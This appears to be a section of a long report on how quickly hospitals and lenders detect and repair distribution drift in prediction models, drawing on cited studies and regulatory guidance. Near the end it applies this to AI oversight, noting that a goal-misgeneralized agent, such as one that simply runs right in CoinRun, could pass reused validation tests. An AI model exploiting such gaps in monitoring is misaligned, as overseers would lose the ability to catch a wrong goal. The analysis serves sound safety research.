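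This is evidence that a model can withstand a visible shift, but the charts could have missed a moderate decline. They covered 3,035 visits, or about 250 a month, and only about 34 visits each month had a positive culture. With so few cases, a monthly AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05, and the monthly values ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. A lasting drop of 0.05, as large as the one in Kopanitsa's sepsis system, would be no bigger than ordinary noise. A chart that raises an alarm only when one month is three standard errors from the average would take more than three years, on average, to detect it. A CUSUM would be faster because it adds up evidence from successive months.

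Monthly checks can also miss a brief shift. Noori and colleagues found that a New York model that predicts whether patients will keep appointments performed worse during severe weather. A few bad days can have little effect on a monthly average, but the model may fail the same way in the next storm.

### Alarms that don't wait for outcomes

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested several label-free monitors on 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A monitor that combined the images with a classifier's outputs detected the first wave after a delay. The classifier's average AUROC over 14 findings hardly changed.

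The number of X-rays strongly affected whether the monitor detected a change. Kore and colleagues artificially increased the share of male patients and tested the monitor with different sample sizes. With 500 images, it never found a significant difference. With 4,000, it found one when the increase reached 40%. Other changes were easier to detect, and the monitor found an increase of 5% in patients aged 18 to 35. The researchers note that a large provider might collect 4,000 new X-rays in days, while a small one might need months. At a small clinic, a monitor that needs no labels could therefore be slower than one whose labels take a week to arrive.

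Subasri and colleagues also used a label-free test in their simulation of seven Toronto hospitals. It detected shifts in patient demographics, the type of hospital, where patients were admitted from, and laboratory tests. They then examined which shifts harmed the model's performance and tried two ways of adapting it. Transfer learning, which continues a model's training on data from a new setting, helped in some types of hospital but not equally in all. Continual learning, which keeps training the model as new data arrive, helped during the pandemic when drift triggered the updates. The team replayed past records, so the results show what a monitor could have caught but not how soon hospital staff would have responded.

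A drift monitor can raise an alarm even when a model has not degraded. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (October 2026) altered the internal representations of two chest X-ray classifiers in directions that had no effect on their outputs. A monitor of the internal representations raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor of the outputs correctly raised none.

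Badea and colleagues also changed the images themselves in 30 ways, such as by blurring or darkening them. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the output monitor in 52%. The change in the classifiers' average predicted probabilities was the best guide to how much their probability estimates had worsened, while changes in the internal representations were no better a guide than assuming average harm every time. Neither classifier met the team's own accuracy standard on the original images, so the percentages may not apply to models in clinical use, though detecting a change would still differ from detecting harm.

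### A shift with a known date

Hospitals know about some shifts in advance and don't need a detector to find them. In October 2015, US hospitals replaced the ninth version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9) with the tenth (ICD-10), and the number of codes rose from about 13,000 to about 68,000. A model that used the old codes as inputs would then receive different data about the same kinds of patients.

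Fernández-Narro (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, studied the effect in 239,246 admissions to the Boston hospital that Guo and colleagues used. The study grouped the old and new codes into shared categories, such as diseases of the circulatory system, but the data still fell into two distinct periods, roughly before and after the switch. Models that predicted deaths in the hospital generally did better on data from the same period as their training data. The overall death rate stayed stable, but the relationship between some code categories and death changed, so there was concept drift as well as input drift. The new codes may also have caused part of the decline that Guo and colleagues found over the same years.

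The study can't show how quickly a monitor would have detected the switch. To protect patients' privacy, the hospital's records give only approximate dates, and the estimated year of an admission can be off by one. The break in the data appears around 2014, a year before the actual change. The link between the data and the models' performance is also based on only 12 yearly groups.

Because the date of this shift was known in advance, hospitals could prepare for it without having to detect it. Their staff could have translated the codes, tested each affected model and planned any retraining before the switch. Knowing the date doesn't guarantee that anyone will do this work, though. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* lists changes to data codes among the common causes of faulty alerts. Staff have to know which models use a code before they can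 check how a new version of it will affect those models.

### Measured and inferred times

Of the cases here, only Michigan's pause has a measured time between a shift and a response by hospital staff. The interval for the veterans' score is also measured, but it ends when researchers began their analysis. The other times are inferred from past data, sample sizes or the date of a planned change.

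| Shift | Signal | Who or what noticed | Time to notice | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 at the University of Michigan | Too many sepsis alerts | Nurses | At most 3–4 weeks, when the hospital paused the alerts | Measured |
| COVID-19 at 24 US hospitals | Share of patients triggering sepsis alerts | A control chart, if one had been running | About 2 weeks | Inferred |
| Gradual decline in Kopanitsa's four systems | Calibration slope | Later analysis | About 3 months, plus label lag | Inferred |
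| Gradual decline in Systems A and B | AUROC | Later analysis | More than 6 months | Inferred |
| Fewer hospitalizations and deaths among US veterans | More false positives | Researchers | Analysis began 22 months after the last outcomes | Measured; when staff noticed is unknown |
| COVID-19 in Ontario chest X-rays | Images and model outputs | A label-free monitor, tested on past data | Days to months to collect 4,000 images | Inferred |
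| Switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 | Published date of the change | Staff who planned for it | Before the shift | Inferred |

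## How soon do lenders notice, and how old are their models?

Lenders usually wait much longer than hospitals to learn whether a prediction was right. A borrower can take a year or more to default, and a lender can't count a loan as good until that time has passed. Lenders therefore look for early warnings in the mix of applicants and borrowers, which they can measure immediately.

### The wait for defaults

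Lenders estimate the probability of default with models called scorecards, which are often logistic regressions. Default usually means that a customer has missed three payments in a 12-month cycle, according to *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). In the paper's example, a lender takes on 100 customers with an average predicted risk of 5%. If the scorecard is accurate, about five should default, but the lender has to wait 12 months to find out.

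Once the outcomes arrive, a large lender needs little extra time to detect a shift. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 loans a month and its default rate rises from 5% to 6%. A CUSUM with one false alarm a year would need about 3,900 loans, or 12 days' worth, to detect the rise, by the finer approximation used earlier for hospital death rates. The alarm would come a year and 12 days after the shift.

The lender could get a partial answer sooner, because a default is known as soon as it happens. It can compare the number of defaults among six-month-old loans with the number earlier loans had at the same age. But retraining requires good loans as well as bad ones, and the lender can't confirm that a loan is good until the full period has passed.

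*Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) shows how a complex model can lose its advantage over a simpler one during this wait. Hand used data on 92,258 customers who took out 24-month personal loans from a major UK bank between 1993 and 1997. He trained a simple linear model and a more complex decision tree on some of the first 5,000 customers, then applied both to later customers. The tree made less costly errors at first, but its advantage began to fade around the 40,000th customer.

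The label lag would have taken up nearly all of that useful life. The bank would not have known every outcome for the first 5,000 customers until two years after the last of them borrowed. By then it would have been considering roughly its 40,000th customer, so the tree would have gone into service just as its advantage was disappearing.

### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) lets a lender check for input drift without waiting for defaults. The lender divides customers into bands, either by predicted risk or by an attribute such as income. It then compares the share of customers in each band now with the share when it built the model:

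PSI = Σ (cᵢ − bᵢ) · ln(cᵢ / bᵢ),

where bᵢ is the baseline share in band i and cᵢ is the current share. The result equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old distribution to the new one plus the divergence in the other direction. It is zero if the shares are identical.

Here is an invented example with three bands of predicted risk.

| Risk band | Baseline share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
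|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 35% | 0.15 · ln(0.35/0.20) = 0.084 |
| Medium | 60% | 50% | −0.10 · ln(0.50/0.60) = 0.018 |
| Low | 20% | 15% | −0.05 · ln(0.15/0.20) = 0.014 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.12 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial one. The example falls in the middle range, even though the share of high-risk customers has risen by 75%.

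*CredWise* (2026) reports PSI values measured on loans from LendingClub, a US online lender, comparing loans from 2017 and 2018 with a training period that ran from 2007 to 2016. The largest shift was in revolving utilization, the share of available revolving credit that borrowers were using, where the PSI rose from 0.097 in 2017 to 0.331 in 2018. The PSI for interest rates rose from 0.074 to 0.153, and the other ten attributes listed stayed below 0.1 in both years.

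A lender that checked these attributes once a year would have had no warning in 2017 and a strong one in 2018. Banks have enough data to check more often. A typical South African bank can score more than 10,000 applicants a month for a new product, as du Pisanie and colleagues report, so it could notice a change in its applicants within about a month.

### Weak thresholds

The thresholds of 0.1 and 0.25 are rules of thumb. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that lenders use them without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss real shifts. Both error rates depend on the number of customers and the number of bands.

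When nothing has changed and the baseline sample is very large, the PSI multiplied by the number of current customers approximately follows a chi-square distribution. With ten equal bands and only 100 current customers, the PSI would exceed 0.1 by chance in about a third of checks. With 10,000 customers, it would exceed 0.0017 by chance in only one check in 20. A lender with 10,000 customers that waits for a PSI of 0.1 is therefore ignoring values up to nearly 60 times as high as 0.0017.

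Small samples caused even more trouble in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), which ran several detectors for 30 days on data with no drift. With fewer than 200 cases a day, the PSI raised false alarms nearly every day. In practice, according to *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023), fixed thresholds lead lenders to rebuild models too often when samples are small and not often enough when they are large.

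A few customers can also have a disproportionate effect on the PSI. A band that grows from 0.1% to 2% of customers adds 0.057, more than half the lower threshold. If a band that was empty when the lender built the model gains a single customer, the PSI becomes infinite.

One remedy is to calculate the PSI's margin of error, using the formula in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025), and then test whether chance could explain a change. But in a large sample, almost any change will be statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a sample of 100,000 customers in which the share of men moves from 50% to 50.5%. In a standard test, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance is 0.15%, but the PSI is only 0.0001 and few lenders would care about the change.

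A useful threshold therefore has to reflect both how large a shift the lender can tolerate and how much the index varies by chance. The Population Resemblance Statistic is designed to account for both. Du Pisanie and colleagues also suggest reporting the overlap between the two distributions, which is easier to explain to managers. In the three-band example, the overlap is 85%.

### What the index can't show

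Even with a perfect threshold, the PSI measures only a change in P(x). Suppose customers in the three bands have default risks of 15%, 5% and 1%, and the model predicts those risks correctly. When the shares change as in the table, the overall default rate rises from 6.2% to 7.9% and the PSI is 0.12, but every prediction is still right. If the shares instead stay the same and the default rate doubles in every band, the PSI is zero, although the overall rate reaches 12.4% and every prediction is half the real risk.

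The second case can happen when living costs or interest rates rise. Borrowers may have the same recorded attributes but less money left for repayments. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn of this for collections scorecards, which estimate whether customers who are already behind will repay. Economic changes may take time to appear in the recorded attributes, so the scorecard can look stable while its customers' difficulties grow.

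False alarms can come from the way lenders record data. Suppose a scorecard treats more than two credit inquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit record for a marketing campaign, every potential customer gains an inquiry. The PSI rises and some customers' scores get worse, even though nobody has become less likely to repay.

A lender can also miss a real shift by monitoring only the average predicted risk. If a change in one attribute raises the predictions and a change in another lowers them, the average may hardly move. Checking each attribute separately would reveal both changes but would also cause more false alarms.

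### Good rankings with wrong probabilities

Even after outcomes arrive, a lender can miss the problem by choosing the wrong performance measure. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained three types of model on 134,804 LendingClub loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The best model's AUROC was 0.652 on held-out loans from 2013 and 0.659 on the 2016 loans. The other two also ranked the later loans slightly better.

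Meanwhile, the recorded default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. A lender that priced 10,000 loans for the old rate would have had about 770 more defaults than it expected. The models' calibration error was between 0.071 and 0.081, measured as the average gap between predicted and observed default rates across ten equal groups of borrowers.

Shoeibi and colleagues then recalibrated the models by changing only the intercept. This corrected most of the visible problem, cutting the error to between 0.005 and 0.029. They also trained new models on 2016 loans, but these ranked loans by risk only slightly better than the old ones, with AUROC higher by 0.008 to 0.016. However, they chose the new intercept using the actual 2016 default rate, which a lender would not know until long after making the loans.

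The study can't establish that borrowers became riskier. Its models learned from recorded defaults, which are a proxy for creditworthiness, and lenders have no such records for applicants they reject. The dataset also leaves out loans that were still in progress when it was compiled. Defaults can become known early, while full repayment comes late, so this omission can inflate the default rate among recent loans. For example, if 150 of 1,000 loans will eventually default, but so far 120 have defaulted and 400 have been repaid, the recorded default rate is 120 out of 520, or 23%, though the real rate is 15%.

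The audit also cannot rule out a moderate change in who defaults. To test their method, Shoeibi and colleagues altered some of the 2016 outcomes using a rule based on borrowers' debt and credit scores. Changing 1.5% or 4.6% of the outcomes produced no clear signal, and changing 9.2% produced a clear signal for only one of the three types of model.

### Defaults that payment relief hides

Payment relief can lower the recorded default rate. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many lenders let borrowers postpone payments, in some cases because governments required it. A postponed payment doesn't count as missed, so a borrower who could not have paid may never meet the definition of default.

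Suppose a model correctly predicts that 80 of 1,000 borrowers will be unable to keep up their payments. If 50 of the 80 receive relief for the whole outcome period, the lender records 30 defaults, and the model seems to overstate risk by a factor of nearly three. Recalibrating it to the recorded outcomes would lower the average prediction from 8% to 3%. If relief then ended and borrowers' circumstances stayed the same, the recalibrated model would understate risk by the same factor.

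A label-based monitor would correctly raise an alarm in this case, because the relationship between borrowers' characteristics and recorded defaults has changed. But the routine response would make the model worse for lending after the relief ends, so someone has to know about the relief to interpret the alarm. Once the relief ended, the lender would also have to wait a full 12-month outcome period for ordinary repayment data on new loans.

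### How old the models are

Two accounts published together in 2006 give very different impressions of how often lenders replace their models. Hand writes that banks update the rules they use to predict default every few months because performance degrades as customers change. In a response titled *Comment*, the credit-scoring consultant Gayler (2006) writes that the oldest data behind a model is commonly three years old when the lender starts using it. According to Gayler, lenders commonly use the model for another three years, and more than five years of use is "not unknown".

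By Gayler's figures, the oldest data would often be six years old when the lender retired the model, and sometimes more than eight. The first three of those years include an outcome period of at least a year, plus the time the lender needs to collect enough applications, cover seasonal differences, prepare the data, fit the model and install it.

Both accounts could be accurate if lenders often adjusted their models but seldom rebuilt them, though neither author says this or gives survey figures. Both accounts are 20 years old, and software may since have shortened the time needed to build and install a model, but it can't shorten the outcome period. If a lender rebuilt its model every three months and defined default over 12 months, the newest loans in the training data would still be at least a year old at each release.

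Credit modelers have long expected this delay and tried to build models that can tolerate it. Gayler says much of a modeler's value lies in anticipating changes in the data. Modelers prefer predictors that each have a simple relationship with default, because they believe combinations of predictors are less stable over time. A lender that wants a complex model can fit a simple one first, then use the complex one to correct its errors. The simple, more stable model then provides most of the prediction, which limits how far performance can fall.

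This caution may reduce accuracy only slightly. Hand compared a simple linear method with the best published result on each of ten datasets from various fields. On every dataset, the linear method achieved at least 85% of the best method's improvement over guessing the most common class. In linear models, fairly large changes to the weights often make little difference to performance, so a modeler can choose the version that seems least vulnerable to drift.

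Old credit models are therefore weak evidence that slow monitoring is safe in general. Lenders can tolerate a long response time partly because they choose models that degrade slowly, and partly because they can spread the cost of mistakes over thousands of loans.

### What US regulators ask for

On April 17, 2026, US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve announced the change to the banks it supervises in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

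The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes the same basic routine that hospitals use. Banks check a model's outputs against real outcomes and, if performance deviates meaningfully, consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model. The guidance sets no timetable. The frequency of monitoring depends on the model, the availability of new data and how important the model is to the bank.

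The guidance is also voluntary. Regulators will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A small lender could therefore check its scorecard only rarely without breaking any specific instruction in the guidance.

The regulators left generative and agentic AI out of its scope, saying these systems are novel and changing rapidly. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a separate framework for bank examiners on November 4, using "super intelligence" to mean AI. The framework covers AI that makes credit decisions and agents that act on a bank's behalf. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying systems by the possible consequences of failure and the power a bank gives them. By that standard, a simple agent that can initiate transactions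 may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

The framework also covers more than average performance. According to law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring may include real-time observation and may look for rare events that could cause serious harm. Banks may also test how they would detect, contain and suspend a failing system. A monthly PSI calculation would do none of these things. But these practices are suggestions for examiners to consider, and the framework places no new requirements on banks.

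## How far does the repair lag behind the shift?

After an alarm, a model keeps making the same errors until someone repairs it or turns it off. The team has to diagnose the cause, collect enough cases from the new conditions, recalibrate or refit the model, validate the result, get approval and release the new version. Published patient numbers show roughly how long it takes to collect cases, and a few papers give computing times or release dates. Diagnosis and approval are harder to time because papers usually report them only as part of a longer interval, such as the gap between a vendor's release of a new version and a hospital's first use of it.

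### Collecting the new cases

The self-updating COVID-19 models from New York give one of the clearer estimates of the lag. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* covers 25,677 patients admitted to 12 hospitals between April 23, 2020 and April 3, 2022, or about 36 a day. At that rate, the 2,000-patient window takes 55 days to fill with patients admitted after a shift. The hospitals need another 28 days to learn the outcomes of the last patients, so a full window of new cases would be ready about 12 weeks after the shift.

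The monitor could trigger an update after about six weeks, once the outcomes of the first 500 new patients were known, but that update would be based mostly on older cases. During the first wave, the hospitals admitted about 178 eligible patients a day, enough to fill the window in 11 days. At that rate, most of the delay would have been the 28-day wait for outcomes.

Even with these delays, the updates were worth making. Without them, the main model's predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average, and across a wide range of risk thresholds, relying on it would have led to worse decisions than treating all patients alike. Recalibrating the slope and intercept cut the average error to 1.6 points, while adjusting only the intercept cut it to 2.1. The AUROC stayed at about 0.76 throughout.

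Computing an update takes much less time than collecting the cases for it. In *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023) tried several ways of updating a model of COVID-19 deaths, using the records of a million people in the UK. The slowest method, Bayesian updating, took 12 to 24 hours per update. It starts from the old model's estimates and adjusts them to fit the new data.

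### Quick repairs and slow ones

Retraining can need many more cases than recalibration. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) studied a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They fitted it to patients from 2007 to 2009, then updated it repeatedly on 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015. Each update in the table used only the patients since the previous one.

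| Update | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Recalibrate the intercept every quarter | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Refit every quarter | 0.570 | 0.02 |
| Refit every six months | 0.582 | 0.18 |
| Refit every year | 0.592 | 0.50 |
| Refit every two years | 0.601 | 0.57 |

Refitting every quarter made the model's probabilities far too extreme. The calibration slope was 0.02, so when the model gave one patient ten times the odds of another, the real ratio was only about 1.05. A typical quarter had 456 patients and 60 deaths from which to estimate 15 parameters. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had a large rise in creatinine (a sign of kidney trouble), so a refit couldn't estimate the effect of that risk factor.

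Recalibrating the intercept changes only one number, but that could correct much of the drift because mortality had fallen from 17.8% to 13.2%. Schnellinger and colleagues also tried a procedure that used statistical tests to decide whether to leave the model alone, recalibrate it or refit it. At quarterly intervals, it refitted the model five times and did worse than always recalibrating.

The refits came close to the original model's AUROC only when they used two years of patients. Since the outcome is death within a year, a hospital would have to wait a year after the last transplant for the full results. A refit on two years of transplants from after a shift would therefore be ready three years after the shift, and a recalibration on one quarter after 15 months. The experiment leaves out this wait, because it updates the model with one quarter's outcomes and tests it on the next quarter's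 patients, although a hospital could not have known those outcomes in time. The tests of the COVID-19 models included the wait for outcomes, and designs without it gave overly optimistic results.

The US transplant system updated its lung allocation score, which uses a model of this kind, only twice in the decade after adopting it in 2005.

These differences are a problem for a safeguard against goal misgeneralization because it would have to rely on retraining, the slower repair. An agent may need more or fewer new cases than a 15-parameter risk model, but the short repair times in medicine come mostly from recalibration, so they are weak evidence of how long it would take to change a goal.

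### Repairs that do harm

Tanner and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew exactly what had changed. When nothing had changed, every kind of updated model was slightly worse calibrated than the original, because each update fitted some of the chance variation in the new data. A false alarm that leads to an update can therefore worsen the model's calibration as well as take up staff time.

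When the simulated patients began to receive a new treatment, quarterly refitting and Bayesian updating both kept the overall predicted risk close to the real one, but quarterly recalibration continued to overstate it. Refitting was often impossible in a harder version, where people with a less common illness also received the treatment. In the simulations with new patients each month, only 5% of the datasets from the first quarter of treatment contained enough events to refit the model, and only 32% did two quarters later. Bayesian updating did best in this version because it could fall back on the old estimates.

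On real COVID-19 records, no method was best in every period. The first Bayesian update lowered the model's C-index (a version of AUROC for survival times) to 0.76, while the model without updates scored 0.92. This happened mainly because the update's statistical assumptions didn't match those of the original model.

One recalibration failed because conditions changed again before the model was used. The researchers recalibrated the model on data from August to October 2020, between the UK's first two waves, and tested it on data from November to January. The calibration intercept was 3.16, which implies that more than 20 times as many people died as the model predicted. For the original model, fitted during the first wave and never updated, the ratio was less than two. A refitted version avoided the problem, probably because it included local infection rates, which recalibration could not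 add. If conditions can reverse within a few months, an update that takes that long may do more harm than leaving the model alone.

### Updating on a schedule or after an alarm

Alarm-triggered updating is meant to avoid the unneeded updates that a fixed schedule can bring. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared the two approaches on 1.35 million LendingClub loans. They trained a model to predict defaults using loans made before 2010, then tracked it on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018.

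Yearly retraining used the previous three years of loans. The triggered policy first scored the drift in the model's inputs each year. If the score was low, it did nothing. If the score was moderate, it recalibrated the model only if calibration had also become poor. If the score was high, it retrained the model, and also recalibrated it if performance had fallen. Over the nine years this led to one retraining and two recalibrations.

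| Policy | Mean AUROC | Mean calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Triggered updates | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Volatility is the average year-to-year change in AUROC plus the average change in calibration error. Each retraining costs 5 arbitrary units and each recalibration costs 1. The triggered policy's total of 12 apparently includes 5 for training the first model. Triggered updates improved AUROC about 60% as much as yearly retraining did, at roughly a quarter of the cost.

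Yearly recalibration reduced the average calibration error but made performance less steady. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that its flexible corrections overreacted to short-lived noise. The one-year delay could also make performance less steady, even without noise. Suppose a model predicts a default rate of 10%, and the real rate rises from 10% to 15% for two years and then to 20% for two years. Without recalibration, the model's errors are 5, 5, 10 and 10 percentage points. If the lender adjusts it each year to match the previous year's rate, the errors are 5, 0, 5 and 0. The average error falls from 7.5 points to 2.5, but the error changes every year instead of once.

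In that example, most lenders would prefer the less steady model. A model that is equally bad every year has no volatility, and a successful repair adds volatility because it changes performance. Rahman and Tabassum also report a version of the measure that counts only declines. By that measure, yearly retraining was the steadiest policy, at 0.014 compared with 0.017 for triggered updates.

The design also favors the triggered policy. Rahman and Tabassum took their candidate drift thresholds from the nine test years, tried 69 combinations, chose one that gave low volatility within a cost limit, and reported its performance on the same years. A lender in 2010 could not have known which thresholds would turn out best. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that the thresholds came from loans before 2010, which contradicts their account of using the test years.

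Even with that advantage, the difference in volatility is too small to interpret. The 95% interval is 0.026 to 0.069 for triggered updates and 0.028 to 0.066 for yearly retraining. The intervals also look unreliable, since the model without updates has a volatility of 0.032, just outside its interval of 0.033 to 0.078. A likely reason is that the method draws years at random and so loses their order, which can turn a gradual decline into a series of jumps.

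The advantage of yearly retraining in AUROC is much larger, but some of it may come from more data rather than newer data. The first model learned only from loans made between June 2007 and the end of 2009. Shoeibi and colleagues started with models trained on a much larger set of LendingClub loans, and training on newer loans raised AUROC by at most 0.016, compared with 0.053 here.

Rahman and Tabassum also acknowledge that their experiment treats every outcome as known by the end of the year in which the loan was made. If default takes 12 months to confirm, a lender wouldn't have all the outcomes for 2014 loans until the end of 2015. After a shift at the start of 2014, the repaired model would be ready at the start of 2016 instead of 2015. Yearly retraining would also work less well, because its newest usable loans would be a year older.

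The triggered policy has a more basic weakness as a way to catch a wrong goal. It checks the inputs first, so it does nothing when the drift score is low, even if the outcomes show that the model is failing. Pure concept drift would therefore never trigger a repair, whereas yearly retraining would at least bring in the new outcomes eventually.

### Ten years of alarms in veterans' surgery

An alarm based on calibration avoids that weakness. *Emerging algorithmic bias* tested one on records of 1.74 million operations on US veterans. The researchers trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then followed the models from 2014 to 2023. When the alarm, ADWIN, detected worsening calibration, a testing procedure used recent cases to choose between keeping the model unchanged and recalibrating it in one of three ways. The procedure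 could not refit the model.

| Model | Recalibrations | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 | 2014, 2018 |
| Readmission | 6 | 2014 (twice), 2017, 2018, 2020 (twice) |
| Pneumonia | 4 | 2014, 2016, 2020 (twice) |

A yearly schedule would have updated the three models 30 times, compared with 12 here. It would have been too slow in 2020, when two of the models needed two updates each, and probably unnecessary from 2021 to 2023, when none needed any. Eight of the 12 updates came in two years, which is a good reason to use alarms when outcomes arrive within a month.

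The repairs stabilized calibration in all three models but restored accuracy only in the readmission model. But that model began to catch a smaller share of readmissions than it had at the start. Its threshold for flagging patients stayed at 8.8% while readmissions became less common, so lowering the predicted risks would have left more patients below the threshold. A hospital that recalibrates a model may need to reconsider the threshold at the same time.

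The updates also affected groups of patients unevenly. The pneumonia model's accuracy declined more for Black patients than for White patients, and recalibration helped both groups without closing the new gap. The model's calibration had worsened for men but not for women, which narrowed the gap between them. Recalibration then helped men more, leaving a wider gap in later years than the original model had in those years. Women had 9% of the operations, so a single correction mostly reflected men's results.

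Updating the readmission model brought the accuracy gap between men and women back close to its original size. The gap had narrowed only because predictions for men had become worse, so its return doesn't necessarily mean that the update harmed anyone. But updating also tended to widen the calibration gap. A team that validates a repair only on the overall population, or on only one measure, could miss such effects.

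### The Epic sepsis model

The replacement of the Epic Sepsis Model shows how long a repair can take when a vendor supplies a model to hundreds of hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the second version at four US health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at a fifth, Mass General Brigham, and gives the month that version was released.

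| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Epic releases version 1 |
| 2021 | An external validation finds that version 1 ranks patients poorly and has poor calibration |
| November 2022 | Epic releases version 2 |
| August 2023 to November 2024 | The four health systems switch to version 2 |
| August 2025 | 95 healthcare organizations use version 2, and more than 100 still use version 1 |
| February 2026 | The four-system evaluation appears |

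More than a year passed between the critical validation and the new version. The first of the four systems then took about nine months to start using it, and the University of Michigan took two years. Michigan had paused its alerts within weeks of the pandemic's arrival in 2020, but later went back to version 1 and used it until November 2024. Turning a model off can be far quicker than repairing it, but the hospital then loses the model's warnings.

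This timeline reflects more than the response to drift. According to Wong and colleagues, version 1 may have performed poorly because it used antibiotic orders as an input, learned from labels that didn't match clinical definitions of sepsis, and didn't generalize well to new hospitals. Those are faults in the original design. Epic also had to build a new type of model, which takes more work than retraining an old one.

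Local training and testing explain some of the delay after the release. Hospitals train version 2 on their own patients, and they can't simply copy each other's alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one of the four systems needed a threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale, and another needed 37.

Mass General Brigham trained its copy on about 250,000 hospital visits from January to May 2023. It then ran the model from March 17 to August 31, 2024, without showing clinicians the predictions, and had still not decided whether to use it. By the end of the test, the newest training data was 15 months old. Dutta and colleagues found no drift during the test, but a faster-changing condition could have made the model outdated before anyone used it.

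A validation result can also depend on how a hospital defines the outcome. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality rules, 0.89 under the one researchers use most often, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. A team that required an AUROC of 0.90 before release would have approved the model only under the first definition.

Version 2 performed better in the four-system evaluation, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1. But most alerts were still false. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours.

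### Approval before the shift

For medical devices, a regulator may also have to approve the repair. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or authorized more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*. Manufacturers generally lock the models once the devices are on the market. The FDA's adverse event database doesn't capture a gradual loss of performance, so the decision to repair a model usually depends on monitoring by someone other than the FDA.

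A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get approval for changes before they are needed. The plan describes the changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the described changes without a new marketing submission for each one, as set out in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

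The FDA first proposed predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in a 2019 discussion paper and announced final guidance in December 2024. The current version dates from August 2025, and no replacement appeared to have come out by November 2026. In August 2026 an international forum of device regulators finalized its own principles for PCCPs, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The EU's AI Act contains a similar exception for changes that a provider defines in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law doesn't specify how detailed the description must be.

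*Predetermined Change Control Plans* lists triggers for retraining that a plan could use, including a set amount of new data, a drift alarm, a fall in performance, and a fixed weekly or monthly date. With a plan in place, the manufacturer doesn't have to wait for a new review, but still has to collect cases, wait for outcomes and validate the new model.

Some changes still need a new submission, and the guidance explains how to identify them (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Because a plan describes changes to the device rather than causes of drift, a planned retraining could address an unforeseen shift. The plan might not cover a repair that required a different kind of model.

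At least one manufacturer has retrained a device under a plan that the FDA authorized with the original version. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes this update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients whose data was not used in the retraining. It also had to perform no worse than the original in subgroups of patients.

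Those tests protect against a retrained model that is less accurate than the old one. For an agent, reusing the original tests could be a weakness. If every CoinRun test level had the coin at the right-hand end, an agent that just ran to the right would pass both before and after the update. Advance approval would then only return it to use sooner.

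## Would a drift monitor notice a wrong goal?

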